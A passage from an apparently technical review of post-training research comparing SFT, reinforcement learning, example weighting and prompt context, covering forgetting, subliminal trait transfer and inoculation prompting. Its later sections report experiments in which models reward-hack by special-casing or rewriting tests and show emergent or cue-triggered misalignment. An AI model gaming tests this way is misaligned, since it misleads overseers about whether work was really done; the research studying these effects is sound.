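In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) checked whether other parts of reinforcement learning could explain the result. They trained Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on three tasks: IFEval, which tests precise instruction following; MMLU, which tests general knowledge; and Countdown, in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. For SFT, they used correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The table shows the gain on the trained task and the average drop on other tasks, in percentage points. A negative drop is an improvement.

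| Model and method | IFEval gain / drop | MMLU gain / drop | Countdown gain / drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, SFT | 25.2 / 27.8 | 11.1 / 38.5 | 25.5 / 36.4 |
| Llama 8B, REINFORCE | 17.8 / 7.7 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 7.5 / −0.8 |
| Llama 8B, GRPO | 18.4 / 3.4 | 14.6 / −0.2 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, SFT | 24.2 / 5.6 | 9.4 / 14.6 | 10.4 / 29.2 |
| Qwen 7B, REINFORCE | 5.7 / 2.9 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 11.9 / −0.1 |
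| Qwen 7B, GRPO | 17.0 / 0.2 | 8.4 / 0.2 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

REINFORCE in these experiments uses the plain reward instead of an advantage, yet it still caused less forgetting than SFT in every case. Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference, except for the Llama models on IFEval. Chen and colleagues conclude that on-policy data are the main protection against forgetting.

The same table is good evidence that weights matter for the task score. On Countdown, GRPO raised the Llama model's accuracy by 60.4 points and REINFORCE by only 7.5, although both trained on the policy's own answers. REINFORCE's small gain also weakens some of the evidence on forgetting, because a model that hardly changes has little chance to forget. The fairest comparison is Llama trained on IFEval, where GRPO and REINFORCE gained almost the same amount. In that case, REINFORCE lost 7.7 points to forgetting, GRPO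 3.4 and SFT 27.8. The weights affected forgetting too, but much less than switching to SFT did.

The next experiment tested how fresh the answers need to be. Self-SFT, the paper's name for ordinary rejection sampling, trains on correct answers from the starting model. It caused far more forgetting than GRPO, and sometimes more than SFT on the larger model's answers. After training on MMLU, the 1-billion-parameter Llama lost 34.6 points on other tasks with Self-SFT and 28.9 with SFT. A lower learning rate reduced the forgetting, but Self-SFT could not match the original gain, even with more passes over the data.

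This result doesn't fit the KL explanation well. In the digit task, the closest perfect labelling is the original network's own predictions with the wrong labels removed and the rest scaled up, so drawing labels from it amounts to Self-SFT. That method gave the best results there but poor ones here, probably because a digit has only ten possible labels, while an answer can be written in countless ways. Self-SFT drew five answers to each prompt, which can't cover everything the model might have written, so training fits those particular wordings. Across models, tasks and methods, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was only 0.52. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) reports a similar problem in a small experiment. SFT and on-policy distillation moved a model almost equally far by another measure of distance, but the model kept 83% of its earlier performance after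 SFT and 95% after distillation.

Drawing new answers at the start of each pass over the data prevented most of the forgetting. With this method, Iterative-SFT, two Qwen models matched or exceeded SFT's accuracy on IFEval and MMLU, and forgot at most slightly more than they did with GRPO. The comparison also answers the objection about hard prompts, since neither Self-SFT nor Iterative-SFT can learn from a question that the model never gets right, but only Self-SFT causes severe forgetting.

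The evidence is strong that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than ordinary SFT and that fresh data are a large part of the reason. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) adds support from three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters that learned a series of tasks. Mixing in a small number of the model's own outputs cut forgetting by 42–46% compared with ordinary replay of earlier training data.

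On-policy training doesn't always prevent forgetting, though. In a simplified simulation by Chen and colleagues, reinforcement learning also began to cause forgetting when the new task was far from anything the policy already did.

### Changing only the freshness of the data

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning*, wanted reasoning models to reach correct answers with less text. They removed the KL penalty, the division by the standard deviation and the baseline from GRPO, and set the reward to 1 for a correct answer of at most 3,500 tokens and 0 for anything else. These changes reduced GRPO to SFT on the policy's own short, correct answers.

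This simple method cut a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average answer from 10,178 tokens to 2,186 on five mathematics benchmarks, while its accuracy rose from 59.0% to 59.9%. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, a 7-billion-parameter model went from 4,132 tokens to 1,178, and its accuracy fell from 93.0% to 91.4%.

To test the role of sampling, Zhao and colleagues trained the larger model again with the same loss and the same filter on eight answers per question. They generated enough data for 50 steps at once, trained on it for one pass, and ran this cycle seven times. The answers became only modestly shorter, and accuracy on MATH-500 fell substantially. This is the most direct of the three tests because only the age of the answers changed, while the rule for assigning weights stayed the same. But it covers one model and one benchmark, and it measures accuracy and answer length, not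 forgetting.

It is also hard to say how fresh is fresh enough. Chen and colleagues refreshed their data once per pass, which on MMLU probably meant a hundred steps or more, and that was enough to limit forgetting without hurting accuracy. Here a 50-step delay did serious damage. Perhaps old samples go out of date faster when the model's answers are rapidly getting shorter. (Someone who holds the weight view can reply that how often an answer appears in the data is itself a weight, and that developers could correct it for old samples.)

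Weights mattered in this project as well. Zhao and colleagues divided each answer's gradient by the length of the longest answer in the batch. When they divided by the answer's own length instead, which gives tokens in short answers more weight, the smaller model's accuracy and answer length both fell to nearly zero after about 250 steps. Both runs used on-policy data, so using on-policy data does not remove the need for reasonable weights.

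The evidence on task scores is mixed. Sun and colleagues gained more from fresh answers than from switching between logistic losses, and Shao and colleagues found that online rejection sampling beat ordinary rejection sampling. But Chen and colleagues found that SFT on a stronger model's answers raised IFEval scores more than GRPO or REINFORCE did.

### A challenge from distillation, and the evidence on generalisation

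Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, object that comparisons of reinforcement learning and SFT usually change several things at once. They instead studied distillation, which trains a small student model to match a larger teacher's next-token probabilities. Either model can write the training text, so its source can change while the rest of the training stays the same. They trained 1-billion-parameter Llama students on medical, scientific and arithmetic questions, with 8-billion-parameter teachers.

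The best average accuracy was 72% when the student wrote the text and 73% when the teacher did. Forgetting depended mainly on the learning rate. At the lower rate, average performance on other tasks changed by at most 1.3 points, whoever wrote the text. At five times that rate, it fell by 11 to 14 points.

But the learning rate can't explain the earlier results. Shenfeld and colleagues tried a range of rates for both methods and compared the best trade-offs. Chen and colleagues trained their 7- and 8-billion-parameter models at half this experiment's lower rate, and the Llama model still lost up to 38.5 points with SFT.

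The two sets of findings are compatible because they involve different uses of sampling. In reinforcement learning, the policy's own answers supply both the text so far and the next token to reinforce, whereas in distillation the student supplies at most the text so far and the teacher always supplies the target. The experiment therefore suggests that training a model on its own text gives it little protection if the next-token targets come from another model. It doesn't test whether reweighting a model's own answers keeps it close to its starting point.

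The formula for comparing teacher and student affected accuracy more than where the text came from. Forward KL, which averages over the teacher's likely next tokens, gave 71–73% accuracy in every setting. Reverse KL, which averages over the student's, ranged from 35% to 72%. Choosing between them changes the weight on each possible next token, so this result favours the weight view.

Piskorz and colleagues also tested generalisation, which the three controlled studies did not isolate. They trained students on Countdown puzzles with three numbers, then tested them on harder ones with four. Students trained on their own text did 10–15% better, with both forward and reverse KL. But this advantage did not reliably last through 300 further steps of reinforcement learning on four-number puzzles, and the students with the best final results had trained on the teacher's text. The case for on-policy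 data is therefore weaker for generalisation than for forgetting.

### Tests of safety behaviour

The three controlled studies provide little evidence about safety. Chen and colleagues included two safety datasets in their tests of forgetting, but the drops they report are averages over these datasets, mathematics and other tasks, so the change in safety alone can't be determined from them.

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) studied safety directly in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*. They report that reinforcement learning on mathematics and code maintained or improved behaviour on five sets of harmful prompts. However, other groups had trained the SFT models used for comparison on different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sampling. Their theory also depends more on the reward than on the sampling. It predicts no change in safety if an answer's chance of being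 correct is unrelated to its chance of being safe.

*Conditional misalignment* (2026) tests this more directly. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad answers can make a model misbehave in unrelated conversations (emergent misalignment). One defence, inoculation prompting, is to train with an instruction that asks for the bad behaviour, so that the model is less likely to show it without the instruction. When test prompts included the exact instruction, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about 11.7% of the time after on-policy training and 21.8% after training on a Qwen model's outputs. On-policy training also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 substantially, but not Qwen3-32B.

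In distillation, a student can pick up unwanted traits even from text it wrote itself. Piskorz and colleagues told a teacher to reason in Spanish and checked which language its students used. Among students trained on their own text, those trained with reverse KL mostly kept to English, but those trained with forward KL switched to Spanish almost completely. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports the same kind of transfer for misalignment. When a misaligned teacher only scored the tokens of text the student had written, the student still became misaligned, and more strongly than under SFT. The teacher's misalignment could reach the student only through those scores, which act as weights on the student's own tokens.

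## The view that weights fade in large networks

A third view is that weights affect early training but have little influence on the final model. The evidence comes mainly from image classification. Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 small photographs of each from the CIFAR-10 dataset. They multiplied the loss on one class by a constant, using 17 ratios from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs. They trained the network nine times at each ratio, from different random starting points, for 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data) per run.

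Early in training, the network labelled more images as dogs when dogs had the larger weight. This effect then shrank, and by the end the weights had no clear relation to the share of images labelled as dogs. This was true for new images of cats and dogs, for the other eight classes in CIFAR-10, and for random noise. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on the label of a test image, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their starting point. The 82% figure is slightly inflated because each weighting's label was a majority vote over nine runs, which removes some random disagreement. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (Vo, 2025) repeated the experiment with weight ratios up to 128:1, and the differences disappeared by about epoch 230.

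L2 regularisation, which penalises the squared size of the network's parameters, preserved part of the effect of the weights, but dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. A residual network with batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers, still showed an effect after 1,000 epochs. Without batch normalisation it behaved like the ordinary network, and Byrd and Lipton could not explain why.

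Deleting examples also had a lasting effect. Removing part of one class made the network lean towards the other, and extra weight on the remaining examples did not correct this. Deletion is a weight of zero, so the finding that weights fade applies only to differences among positive weights. Filtering and rejection sampling could have lasting effects even if graded weights did not.

Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. The effect of the weights faded there too, but the models with the most extreme weights took more than 100 epochs to settle, whereas developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four.

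### Why positive weights drop out

A small example shows how this happens. Suppose a model has two adjustable numbers, a and b, and two training examples. The model's score is a on the first example and b on the second, and a positive score is correct. The first example has weight 100, so the loss is

100e⁻ᵃ + e⁻ᵇ

Both scores soon become positive, but training continues because larger scores always reduce the loss. If a and b start at zero and the steps are very small, then

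a = log(1 + 100t) and b = log(1 + t)

where t is the number of steps times the learning rate. Now add a new example, absent from training, on which the model's score is a − 2b.

| Training time t | a | b | a/b | Score on the new example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.62 | 0.69 | 6.7 | 3.23 |
| 10 | 6.91 | 2.40 | 2.9 | 2.11 |
| 100 | 9.21 | 4.62 | 2.0 | −0.02 |
| 10,000 | 13.82 | 9.21 | 1.5 | −4.61 |
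| 1,000,000 | 18.42 | 13.82 | 1.3 | −9.21 |

With equal weights, a and b would always be equal, so the new example's score would be negative from the start. With weights of 100 and 1, the score is positive until t = 98 and negative afterwards, so both models then give the example a negative score. The extra weight never makes a exceed b by more than log 100, or about 4.6. As a and b grow, this difference has less effect on their ratio, which determines the sign of the score.

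Linear classifiers behave this way in general if some boundary classifies every training example correctly. Gradient descent then moves towards the maximum-margin boundary, the one farthest from the nearest training points. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2022), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, explain why weights don't change this boundary. Giving a point a weight of 3 is the same as including it three times, and the extra copies don't move the boundary.

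The weights still affect the probabilities. If a logistic function turns the scores into probabilities, at t = 100 the model gives the wrong label a probability of about 0.01% on the first example and 1% on the second. Both keep shrinking, but the second stays about 100 times as large. This difference doesn't affect a classifier that reports only its top label, but it could matter for a language model, because its outputs are sampled from the probabilities and users may send the same kind of prompt millions of times.

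Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved that a linear model trained on separable data converges to the maximum-margin direction under any positive weights within fixed bounds. Their bound on the remaining error shrinks very slowly, in proportion to 1/log t after t training steps. The weights affect only the constant in front, which tends to be smaller if the points nearest the boundary have the most weight. Well-chosen weights can therefore speed up training without changing the direction it converges to. Xu and colleagues also proved that neural networks approach the best possible margin whatever the weights, provided the parameter penalty is vanishingly weak. That proof assumes that multiplying all the parameters by some factor multiplies the output by a fixed power of that factor, which isn't exactly true of the transformers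 used as language models.

The theory also explains the effects of L2 regularisation and dropout. An L2 penalty or early stopping keeps the scores from growing indefinitely, so a lead of 4.6 never becomes negligible. Dropout doesn't limit the scores, so it doesn't preserve the weights' effect.

### The role of the loss function

Wang and colleagues attribute the fading to the exponential tail of the loss, not to the network's size. In the example, that tail is why a weight of 100 only adds a constant to the score. They replaced it with a polynomial tail, such as 1/a for large a. With 1/a, the ratio a/b settles at the cube root of 100, about 4.6, and the score on the new example stays positive however long training lasts.

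They tested this on networks trained until they fitted every training example. One task was telling cats from dogs, with ten times as many cats as dogs, and another was identifying hair colour in photographs of celebrities. With weights to correct the imbalance, the polynomial loss beat the usual cross-entropy loss by up to 9% in test accuracy. Stopping training early improved the results of both weighted losses.

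This result doesn't show that weights keep their effect in the usual alignment methods, because SFT uses cross-entropy and DPO uses a logistic loss, and both have exponential tails. If developers trained on a fixed, separable dataset for long enough, we should expect the effect of positive weights on its examples or pairs to fade.

### One optimum for many objectives

Davis and Recht make a similar argument about reinforcement learning. Different weights can make training maximise different increasing functions of the pass rate, but a sufficiently expressive policy maximises all of them by answering every prompt correctly with probability 1. They compare choosing between GRPO and REINFORCE to choosing between logistic and hinge loss in classification. On separable data, both losses lead to the same boundaries, and neither is best for every task.

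The argument is correct, but a policy with a pass rate of 1 can still divide its probability among the correct answers in any way. It could always write long, flattering correct answers or always write short, plain ones, and both policies would score the same under every h. The shared optimum therefore does not determine traits that the reward ignores. Davis and Recht also note that h may affect the path of training, and few real runs reach a pass rate of 1 on every prompt.

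A KL penalty removes the shared optimum. Suppose the reference model has pass rate p₀ on a prompt, and training maximises h(p) minus β times the KL divergence. Setting the derivative to zero gives

log[p/(1 − p)] = log[p₀/(1 − p₀)] + h′(p)/β

With β = 0.2 and a hard prompt with p₀ = 0.01, the best possible policy has a pass rate of 60% if h(p) = p and 82% if h(p) = log p. On a prompt with p₀ = 0.5, both objectives lead to about 99%. So the choice of weights still matters on hard prompts, even with unlimited training and a perfectly flexible policy. Like L2 regularisation in a classifier, the penalty stops training from pushing the probabilities to their limits.

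### Differences between classifiers and alignment training

Alignment training differs from these classification experiments in several ways, most of which make fading less likely. The simplest difference is that SFT and DPO usually make only a few passes over their data, while the weights in the BERT experiment took over 100 passes to fade. Even if the theory applies exactly, developers normally stop training while the weights still matter.

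Online reinforcement learning can make many more updates, but the policy generates new answers at each step instead of fitting a fixed set, and the example weights affect what it generates next. If training drives the pass rate on a hard prompt to nearly zero, correct answers to it stop appearing, and later updates have nothing to reinforce. An early difference can therefore become permanent. Methods that subtract the group's mean reward also stop learning from a prompt once every answer is correct, whereas in the classifier example the weights faded because the scores kept growing after both examples were correct. In the MaxRL experiment on grade-school maths, MaxRL's lead over GRPO appeared only late in training, which is the opposite of fading.

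The theorems assume positive weights, so they don't apply when GRPO or DPO pushes down bad answers. If the second example in the toy model had weight −1, its loss would be −e⁻ᵇ, and training would push b down without limit, making the model more and more confidently wrong on that example. *Filter-then-Weight* (2026), which describes a way to choose and weight fine-tuning data, found that allowing negative weights destabilised training.

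Conflicting examples also limit this view. When Byrd and Lipton flipped the labels on 5% of their photographs, the weights still had little effect, because the photographs were all different and the network could memorise the wrong labels. But if a dataset contains two different answers to the same prompt, no network can give both probability 1. *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models* (Thrampoulidis, 2024) analyses this case for a linear model on top of fixed representations of the preceding text. The words "She is excellent at her role as a" might precede "doctor" in some training texts and "lawyer" in others. With enough parameters, the model learns probabilities for these words that match their relative frequencies, and further training doesn't erase the difference. The part of the solution that keeps growing depends only on which words ever occur in that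 context.

When a prompt has several answers, their weights act like frequencies. If two answers have weights 3 and 1, the best fit gives them probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, however large the network is. So differences in weight between answers to the same prompt should last, while differences between prompts may fade if each prompt has a single answer. Xu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for classifiers, finding that the weights continue to determine the solution for any part of the data that no boundary can separate.

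### Evidence from language models

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to repeat Byrd and Lipton's test on a generative language model, with different example weights on a fixed dataset and measurements over many epochs. The closest evidence comes from reinforcement learning. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to compare training choices, mostly on mathematics with an 8-billion-parameter model. It fitted an S-shaped curve to each run's pass rate on held-out problems, to separate how efficiently a method improves from the maximum pass rate it approaches.

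Several changes to the weights mainly affected efficiency. Dividing the advantages by the standard deviation within each group, dividing them by the standard deviation across the whole batch, and not dividing them at all gave similar results. Different ways of averaging over tokens and answers also made little difference to the ceiling, although giving each prompt equal weight did best. *Magistral* (2025), a report on Mistral's reasoning model, likewise found no significant difference between three ways of normalising advantages, either in test performance or in how quickly the answers grew longer.

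Permanently dropping a prompt once the policy answered it correctly at least 90% of the time did raise the ceiling. So did replacing PPO-style clipping, which gives some tokens zero weight, with a loss that caps importance ratios but keeps every token. But when Khatri and colleagues put clipping back into their final recipe, the ceiling was similar and training was only less efficient, so the effect of a weighting rule can depend on the rest of the recipe. Estimated ceilings varied by about 0.02 across repeated runs of that recipe, so differences that small are weak evidence of a real effect.

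These results support a weaker version of the fading view, that some reasonable weightings differ mostly in speed, but they don't show that weights in general stop mattering. None of the three normalisation rules divides by the group's mean reward, the change that set MaxRL apart from GRPO. Khatri and colleagues also measured average pass rates, which can hide differences in how many problems a model can solve with many attempts, and in traits such as tone or flattery.

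For fine-tuning on fixed data, the evidence favours a real effect at ordinary training lengths. In *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting* (2025), weighting whole examples reduced forgetting when Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, was fine-tuned on mathematics. Weighting individual tokens protected old abilities about as well or slightly worse, and the model struggled to learn the new task. In *Filter-then-Weight*, adding non-negative weights after filtering improved results if the calculation accounted for how the optimiser rescales gradients, and made them worse if it didn't. *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026), a survey, concludes that weighting examples by difficulty or value speeds up training and improves final performance. Xu and colleagues' theory predicts the faster training. The better final performance is also compatible with it, because fine-tuning normally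 ends long before the effect of the weights would fade.

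## The view that content and context decide what is learned

In the common update, the weight w is a single number, but the gradient it multiplies, ∇log π(y|x), depends on every token of the answer y and on the prompt x. If a model trains on an answer that is long, polite and correct, it becomes more likely to be all three, and the weight can't limit the update to one of them. On the fourth view, the content of the answer and prompt matters more than the weight. Two training runs with identical weights can teach different behaviour, and a filter can remove every bad answer and still leave data that teach the bad behaviour.

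### More reward hacking from honest answers

In a 2025 experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, only on honest answers, and it hacked more. They gave it programming problems with test cases, one of which was wrong. A correct program fails that test. To pass them all, the model has to special-case its code, for example by recognising the faulty test's input and returning the value the test expects, which the researchers counted as a hack.

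To generate training data, they added a system prompt (a standing instruction before the user's message) that told the model to pass the tests even if it had to write special cases for them. With this prompt, the model hacked 28% of the time. They drew ten answers to each problem, selected non-hacks, and used a language model judge to remove any remaining hacks. A manual check caught two or three that the judge had missed. This left 146 examples of honest code.

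They then fine-tuned the model on these answers in two separate runs, giving every answer weight 1 in both. One run kept the hack-encouraging prompt, and the other deleted it, so the model learned to give the same answers to the problem alone. On new problems from the same source, hacking fell after training with the prompt, as one would expect, but rose significantly after training without it.

Its hack rate nearly matched that of a model trained only on hacks. This comparison overstates the effect, because the model trained on hacks still had the hack-encouraging prompt in its training data, and such data may partly teach a model to hack when told to. Training on hacks with the prompt deleted raised the hack rate the most.

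The effect also appeared in a multiple-choice version, which needed no judge because the model reasoned about the problem and then chose between an honest program and a special-cased one. The researchers also trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's honest answers. When the prompt was deleted, GPT-4o hacked more than before training, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which started with high hack rates, hacked less. But in every model, deleting the prompt led to more hacking than keeping it.

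The main objection is that, although the labels were perfect for the code, training gave the same weight to reasoning about hacks that came before it. The model mentioned the test cases in half of the reasoning passages, said it intended to pass them in 32%, and pointed out that one was wrong in 20%. In a few, it considered working around the faulty test but decided against it.

Some invented numbers show how this could raise the hack rate. Suppose that, without the special prompt, a model thinks about passing the tests 10% of the time, hacks in 60% of those cases, and never hacks otherwise, for a hack rate of 6%. After training on honest answers, half of which discuss the tests, it might think about them 50% of the time and hack in 30% of those cases, for a hack rate of 15%. If it had instead started out thinking about the tests 80% of the time, the same training would have lowered its hack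 rate from 48% to 15%, which would explain why the GPT-4.1 models improved. The researchers didn't train on the code alone, which would have been the obvious test of this explanation.

Deleting the prompt also made the data off-policy. The model wrote the answers under prompt x, and training raised their probability under a different prompt, x′. With importance ratios as weights, the average update over the honest answers would be

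Σ π(y|x) × [π(y|x′)/π(y|x)] × ∇log π(y|x′) = Σ ∇π(y|x′)

where both sums run over honest answers. The right-hand side is the gradient of the probability of an honest answer under x′, so the corrected update would reduce hacking, at least on average and leaving aside the best-of-ten selection. Different weights could therefore have reversed the result in principle. But filtering uses only weights of 1 and 0, and those weights gave the wrong prediction. So would any forecast based only on how the weights line up with hacking in the final code, such as a simple use of the Price equation from evolutionary biology.

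### Traits passed on through lists of numbers

Even a filter that checked every word of the reasoning could miss a trait. In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, a model picks up a trait from data that never mention it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. A system prompt tells a teacher model that it loves cats, and the teacher then continues lists of three-digit numbers. A filter discards outputs that contain anything else. A student, the same model without the prompt, trains on the remaining lists with ordinary SFT. When asked to name its favourite animal, the student may now say the cat.

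The usual explanation is that the teacher's preference slightly changes which numbers it writes. Because the student starts from the same parameters, training it to imitate those numbers also moves it towards the teacher in other ways. The example weights don't cause this, since every list has weight 1 whether or not the teacher has a preference.

Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. They mostly used LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices and leaves the model's own parameters unchanged. As they made the matrices larger, the effect grew and then shrank, and it disappeared when they trained all the model's parameters. It also depended on the system prompt. One student trained on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when tested with the system prompt used in training, and in 12.9% when tested without a system prompt.

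Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, disagree about LoRA. They found subliminal learning while training all the parameters of Pythia, a 160-million-parameter model, so the effect is not just an artefact of LoRA. They also found it between models with different starting parameters, training data, sizes and architectures, though it was usually much weaker. In the runs where a student clearly beat the controls, the favoured animal's probability rose by a median of 35.3 percentage points when teacher and student were the same model, and by 0.8 points when they differed in both starting parameters and the order of their pretraining data. The effect therefore mainly concerns developers who train a model on the output of a closely related one.

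Tang and colleagues also replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers, drawn to match how often the teacher put each number first. These lists kept 40–92% of the effect in Pythia models and 5–36% in OLMo, another model family. A frequency works like a weight, so in principle a developer could remove this part of the signal by reweighting the lists. To do so, the developer would need to know what the same model would have written without the preference, which can't be determined from the lists alone.

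Subliminal learning may have contributed to the hacking result, since the effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini, which had written the answers. It is unlikely to explain the whole result, because the other models showed the effect too.

### Clean data that strengthen bad data

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean data to a contaminated dataset can strengthen the effect of the contamination. They fine-tuned small open models on examples chosen to pass on an unwanted trait. On their own, these examples had little or no effect. When the researchers added clean examples of the same kind of task, the models acquired the trait, but showed it mainly in response to a cue that had appeared only in the bad examples' prompts. If each example had its own fixed effect, the clean data would have diluted the contamination, because each bad example still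 had weight 1 and its share of the total had fallen.

They explain this with a simple regression that penalizes large coefficients. In the bad examples, the task and the cue always occur together, so either could account for the trait, and the model mostly links it to the task. The trait then stays hidden in ordinary conversation, where the task doesn't come up. Clean examples show the task without the trait, which leaves the cue as the better explanation.

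The regression reproduces the general pattern, but it doesn't explain why a large enough set of bad examples can sometimes pass on the trait without any clean data. Apart from a small image classifier, the evidence comes from two small language models and data the researchers built for the purpose. Clean data had to resemble the bad data to have much effect, and unrelated instructions usually had little or none.

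The update here is still a weighted sum that includes the clean examples. But an example's effect depends on what else is in the sum, so a developer can't show that a batch of data is harmless by training on that batch alone.

### Labelling bad text instead of down-weighting it

If context has this much influence, developers can use it deliberately by changing what surrounds an answer and leaving the answer's weight at 1. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, compared this approach with filtering and reweighting during pretraining. They trained models of 124 million parameters, tiny by current standards, on 3.3 billion tokens. They wanted the models to avoid producing toxic language, personal information or, for code, breaches of the Python style guide. An automatic scorer rated every sentence or line.

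In conditional training, each sentence or line keeps its full weight, but a marker in front of it labels it as good or bad. The researchers prompted the model with the "good" marker to generate text. They compared this method with filtering, which drops low-scoring documents, with reward-weighted regression applied sentence by sentence, and with a variant of that regression that subtracts a baseline from the reward.

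Conditional training cut the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011. It was the only method to give one of the best trade-offs between good behaviour and general ability on all three tasks. General ability here mainly means how close the model's text stayed to GPT-3's. Filtering also did well, and did best on Python style, but it reduced general ability more than any other method on two of the tasks. Both reward-weighting methods improved behaviour only slightly and still reduced general ability. The main exception was a test of programming ability, where filtering and the reward-weighting methods matched or beat conditional training.

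With unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model, conditional training and filtering by sentence should give the same result, because the text that follows a "good" marker is the good text. A real model trained with markers can also learn grammar and facts from the bad text without producing such text by default, while filtering gives the bad text zero weight and discards that information. The comparison is imperfect, however, because the filter removed whole documents while the markers applied to single sentences.

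### Asking for the unwanted behaviour during training

Inoculation prompting asks for an unwanted trait in the fine-tuning prompts but not when the model is used afterwards. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, provide the clearest case of a model learning different behaviour from the same answers with the same weights. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to school maths problems, rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then tended to use both Spanish and capitals in unrelated conversations. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered those conversations in English, often in capitals. When the prompts included an instruction about capitals instead, it answered in Spanish without capitals.

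The gradient explains how this can happen. Suppose a single trainable number sets the log-odds that the model answers in Spanish, and let p be the probability that it does. Training on a Spanish answer with weight 1 pushes that number up by 1 − p. Without the instruction, p might be 0.01, so the push is 0.99. With the instruction, p might be 0.95, so the push is 0.05, about a twentieth as strong. The instruction doesn't change the push towards capitals. Changing the answer's weight couldn't produce this result, because it would scale both pushes equally. Weighting tokens individually couldn't either, since every word is both Spanish and in capitals.

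Tan and colleagues offer much the same explanation, that training on a trait puts less pressure on the model to change in general when the prompt already leads it to expect that trait. They also tested the method on emergent misalignment, the spread of a narrow bad habit to unrelated conversations. An instruction that called the model a malicious, evil assistant almost eliminated the wider misbehaviour in three datasets, though the model still learned the narrow habits, such as writing insecure code. The instruction had to describe the trait. For insecure code, a similar instruction that didn't mention the errors did not work.

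Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) arrived at the method independently and, in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested it on four kinds of flawed training data. In one test, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on programs that all hard-coded the answer to a visible test. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model solved more problems correctly after training than before. Judging by the example weights alone, one would have expected a worse model, because every training example was a hack. The method also reduced flattery of users with wrong answers, toxic replies, and reliance on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews.

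Instructions that brought out the unwanted behaviour more strongly before training usually worked better afterwards, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90. But small changes of wording could matter a great deal. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced flattery, while the same sentence beginning with "Respond" was much less effective. Early tests also suggested that the protection may weaken with longer training. Inoculation made two of six models more likely to misbehave when asked to.

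### Behaviour that returns on cue

According to *Conditional misalignment*, Anthropic found that inoculation also cut emergent misalignment by 75–90% in a production reinforcement learning setting, and began using it to train Claude. But the paper shows that a model can pass ordinary tests and still misbehave when a prompt resembles the training context.

In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), the training instruction contained an invented token, but ordinary words with related meanings could bring back the bad behaviour. Without a cue, the misalignment rate was 0.21 on questions similar to the training data and 0.17 on others. With "quarantine" in the system prompt, the rates rose to 0.51 and 0.37. Even a negated version of the training instruction often triggered misbehaviour.

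*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that the prompts that bring back a behaviour after inoculation prompting tend to be those that put the network into an internal state close to the one it was in during training. This similarity was a better predictor than the wording. The result is a correlation from two behaviours in one model family. It fits the idea that inoculation makes a behaviour less common by default but leaves the model able to produce it.

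Adding clean data can make misalignment depend more on the prompt. When Clarke and colleagues mixed inoculated reward hacks with clean answers given under an ordinary assistant prompt, misalignment under the inoculation instruction more than doubled compared with training on the hacks alone, while misalignment under the ordinary prompt hardly changed. The clean answers had taught the model to treat the instruction as the cue for misaligned behavior.

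One remedy is to vary the prompts on the clean examples. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) does this with neutral prompts, unrelated statements and negations of the inoculation instruction, to narrow the range of prompts that trigger the trait. Another remedy is to include reasoning in the training answers. In *Conditional misalignment*, this cut DeepSeek-V3.1's misalignment from 18.4% to 3.1% when the test repeated the exact training cue.

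Recontextualisation applies prompt changes to reinforcement learning. In the version that Wichers and colleagues outline, the policy answers an ordinary prompt, and training then updates it as if the prompt had asked for the bad behaviour. The GPT-4o-mini experiment did the reverse. With equal weights, the average update moves the model's behaviour under the training prompt towards its behaviour under the generation prompt. Suppose a model hacks 10% of the time under a neutral prompt and 60% under a prompt that asks for hacks. Training on its answers to the neutral prompt as if they were answers to the second should lower the 60%. It may also lower the 10%, because the model uses the same parameters for both prompts. Swapping the two prompts should raise the 10%, which matches the direction of the GPT-4o-mini result.

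### When removing the bad examples is enough

The best evidence for filtering comes from *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026). Its task is a coding version of the Countdown number puzzle, in which the model completes one Python file and a second file tests the result. The model can cheat by rewriting the test or changing the problem. It earns the training reward by passing the test. A separate check, never used in training, shows whether it really solved the problem.

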